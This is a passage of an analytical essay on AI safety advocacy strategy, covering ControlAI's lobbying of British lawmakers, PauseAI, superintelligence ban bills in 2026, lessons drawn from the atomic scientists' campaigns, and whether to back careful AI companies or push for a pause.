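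*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues instead that safety organisations should take no position on unrelated subjects and should find champions on the left and the right. It compares AI safety advocates to an astronomer who discovers an asteroid heading for Earth but keeps posting about zoning reform. Climate campaigners had a universal message too, but fossil fuel companies spent decades presenting climate action as a left-wing cause. A research institute can follow the paper's advice fairly easily, but it is harder for a movement that recruits through unions and churches, because their members have other causes. PauseAI US tries to recruit broadly while keeping its message bipartisan, and welcomes people with any worry about AI if they accept its proposals.

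Leicht's fear of association with extremists became more concrete on 10 April 2026, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI, which forbids its members to break the law, condemned the attack. Transformer points out that decades of climate activism led to little violence against oil executives, and suggests that organising gives angry people something better to do, though one attack can't settle whether it does.

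Disruptive but non-violent protest may even help. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular but greatly raised the profile of home insulation, and that more moderate groups then won policy changes. AI safety groups may find this harder to repeat if, as Leicht says, outsiders can't tell the moderates from the radicals.

### What ControlAI's briefings achieved

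*The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes the plan Alfour designed for ControlAI. Its staff get a lawmaker's attention, explain that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction, and ask the lawmaker to act. Alfour considers persuasion the easiest step because, in his view, politicians naturally care about the danger once they hear about it. He thinks other policy groups have worried too much about sounding respectable to state the danger plainly.

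Britain was the main test. Leticia García Martínez had no contacts in Parliament when she joined ControlAI's first meetings, but she gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls staffers and members of Parliament telling her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues and the campaign grew faster.

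By May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed the statement, which called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. ControlAI had about three staff working on Parliament and had held more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of the politicians it briefed who were not already supporters went on to sign. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* by lgonza and a co-author, who disclose a conflict of interest because their group works with ControlAI. They compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and rank its recruitment at or near the top. The table shows three of the eight, with monthly rates for MPs only.

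| Campaign | Demand | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | About 46, plus a similar number of peers and 32 members of devolved legislatures | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 192, plus 54 peers | 5½ years | About 3 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | About 7 |
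| The Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 | 3½ years | About 10 |

ControlAI looks less exceptional when the comparison covers only MPs, though it had a small team and a subject few MPs knew. The table also gives some support to the case for a mass movement. The Big Ask got its law in 2008 after about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and the People's Pledge, which also relied on public pressure, contributed to the EU referendum. But voters already knew about both causes, and Zero Hour has used pressure from constituents without winning its law.

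ControlAI's experience suggests that meetings work better than emails. Its British supporters sent more than 10,000 emails, which directly produced an estimated five to ten signatures. García Martínez thinks the emails also made MPs take the subject more seriously, so their indirect effect may have been larger.

Signing a statement commits an MP to very little. A commenter on Alfour's essay counted only 35 MPs, out of 650, among the 112 lawmakers who had signed by February 2026. The commenter looked up five of them and found only one discussing superintelligence. Alfour replied that he was answering experts who had said politicians would not listen to warnings about extinction at all. The signatures refute that prediction, but they don't show that briefings achieve more than other work on AI safety.

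Some supporters went further. In January 2026 Lord Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its help (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September he introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this kind rarely become law.

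The bill partly addresses Leicht's objection about demands that go out of date. It defines superintelligence by what a system could do to human authorities, so Parliament would not have to set a fixed computing threshold. But somebody would have to write rules for identifying systems that were approaching that ability before anyone built one that had it, and those rules would need frequent changes.

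More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, although it was considering narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). It also rejected an emergency "kill switch", arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if other countries still had it (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

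ControlAI had recruited mostly lawmakers who do not control which bills pass. Ministers normally do, and between October 2024 and December 2025 British ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with industry and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is not quite fair, because the campaign had chosen to approach backbenchers. Its supporters also don't all want the same things. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Fortune that success would include "serious and significant investment" in British AI as well as safeguards (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). A campaign can therefore drift from its original aim even when it recruits one lawmaker at a time.

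In practice, the groups combine methods. An MP opening a Commons debate in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI for helping to prepare it (Parallel Parliament, 2025). ControlAI says 30,000 people in Britain and the United States have used its tools to write to lawmakers (ControlAI, 2026).

### What the atomic scientists' failures prove

Both sides also argue from history, often from the career of Leo Szilard. In 2015 Katja Grace, who later wrote about slowing down AI, studied what his foresight had achieved. Szilard realised years in advance that a nuclear chain reaction could produce an enormously powerful bomb and secretly patented the idea in 1934, but the patent neither kept it secret nor interested the military. The Future of Life Institute's *New report* summarises her other findings. Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold sensitive results until the French physicist Frédéric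 Joliot-Curie refused, and Joliot-Curie's paper prompted several countries to start weapons programmes. The earlier secrecy probably slowed Germany's project, which fell far behind for other reasons.

Szilard and Albert Einstein also warned Roosevelt in 1939 that atomic bombs were possible. Roosevelt set up a committee, but it does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Grace's study gives us a reason not to assume that people who predict a technology correctly can control what happens next. It also shows how one dissenter can end an agreement that relies on everyone's restraint, which is a reason to prefer enforceable rules to promises among experts.

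Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis reached the harsher conclusion that anyone who wants to influence decisions reliably has to be the person making them. They drew it from four failures by Szilard, Bohr and their colleagues, who did not gain more influence over the Manhattan Project, prevent the bombing of Japan, convince Truman that the Soviets would soon have a bomb, or secure international control of nuclear weapons. The scientists failed even though they had expertise, prestige and good arguments, and Bohr had met both Roosevelt and Churchill.

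The 1946 campaign contradicts the strongest version of that claim. None of the campaigning scientists had a vote in Congress, but they helped stop the May-Johnson bill and shaped the law that replaced it. Burja and Lerangis could reply that one success does not make influence reliable, and that the scientists still lost on secrecy. But holding office does not make influence reliable either. Truman asked Congress to act quickly on the May-Johnson bill, and the bill still failed.

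Wartime secrecy explains much of the difference. Before Hiroshima, the scientists could not tell a newspaper, a church or a union what they were building, so officials could ignore them with little political risk. Within three months of the bombing, many of the same scientists had made a government bill controversial. Their task was also easier by then, because delaying a bill takes less power than stopping a weapon during a war.

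Scientists campaigned openly for international control of atomic weapons, so secrecy can't explain why it failed. They could reach American voters, but Stalin did not need those voters' support. Outsiders can change a decision when the people making it need something the outsiders can influence. This supports building public pressure in democracies, but it doesn't suggest that a larger American movement would by itself produce an agreement with China.

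### What is different about AI

AI companies own the technology and pay for most of the work on the largest models. In 1946 the American government owned the bomb factories, so Congress only had to decide who would run them. NIH could enforce the biologists' rules by threatening to withdraw their grants. AI developers' investors want a return and have less reason to insist on caution, so the biologists' example of self-regulation through a funder is a weaker guide for AI. Private ownership also gives employees and customers influence that critics of the bomb-makers lacked, as Greg Brockman's decision to stop funding Leading the Future suggests.

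The speed of AI development weakens the lesson that patient institution-building pays off. Physicists had decades to create advisory committees, election funds and public-interest groups. ControlAI says in *Superintelligent AI* that superintelligence could arrive before 2030. If that is right, a campaign that loses its first big bill may not get a second chance. Delay helped the biologists in 1977, but it hurts AI safety advocates because they mostly want new laws, and companies can keep building while legislators argue.

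Szilard hoped that modest gifts from scientists and their supporters would make senators listen. The sums at stake in AI make that much less likely. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI in 2024, though many also worked on other subjects. AI safety donors have shown they can compete in elections, but they had to spend tens of millions of dollars, some of it from people who got rich from AI. One of the better arguments for building a movement is that volunteers and votes could replace some of that money.

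The cryptographers' method works less well when experts disagree. In 1997 eleven specialists explained in a joint report why key escrow was dangerous, and many computer scientists accepted their reasoning. Prominent AI researchers disagree about how likely extinction is and which rules would help, so an official who dislikes one joint report can find respected researchers to write another. The virologists had the same problem. A movement would not settle the technical dispute, but it could give politicians a reason to act while experts still disagree.

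The public was uneasy about AI before most safety groups tried to organise it. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's latest survey, 72% of people in Britain said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. The atomic scientists spent much of their campaign teaching people about the bomb, but AI safety advocates have less need to begin by alarming people. That weakens the lesson that public education must come first. Lawmakers are a partial exception, since ControlAI found that many had never heard of superintelligence. The harder task with voters is to connect a general dislike of AI to particular rules for dangerous models.

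### Stop every developer or help the careful ones?

In September 2026, politicians in the United States and Britain took up the most demanding position in the AI safety debate. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and repeated his call for a pause on advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sobel introduced his British bill five days later. Supporters of such bans want every developer to stop, while other advocates would rather help the most careful companies stay ahead.

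The case for helping careful companies is that somebody will probably build very advanced AI anyway. A leading company that tests its models and accepts regulation could set standards for the others, and a large enough lead would give it time to slow down when the danger grew. If only the careful companies stopped, the reckless ones would take the lead. The British government made a similar point about other countries when it rejected the kill switch.

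Felix de Simone of PauseAI US objects to dividing AI companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" because he thinks they are all in the same dangerous race. A company that must stay ahead to be useful has a reason to cut corners whenever a rival catches up. Outsiders also have trouble judging which company is careful, since evaluators depend on the companies for access. People worried about AI helped found several of the leading developers, so the field has already tried becoming the decision-maker, as Burja and Lerangis recommend. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared this to climate campaigners founding the three biggest oil companies. Founding a company gave these people some control over it but did not free them from competition.

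Anthropic is the obvious test of both strategies. It has funded lobbying for stricter rules, but it also helped weaken SB 1047. In March 2026 protesters rallied at its office against the AI race. One of their demands was that chief executives promise to pause if everyone else does. This is a useful compromise because a careful company could make the promise without giving up its lead to a reckless one. But the promise would mean little unless someone could check that all the other companies had stopped, including those in China.

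Both camps can support independent audits and whistleblower protection, which would be useful whether or not companies paused development. Funding is harder to agree on, because a group that depends on donations from Anthropic or its employees can lobby for audits fairly easily but would struggle to campaign for Anthropic to stop building its next model.
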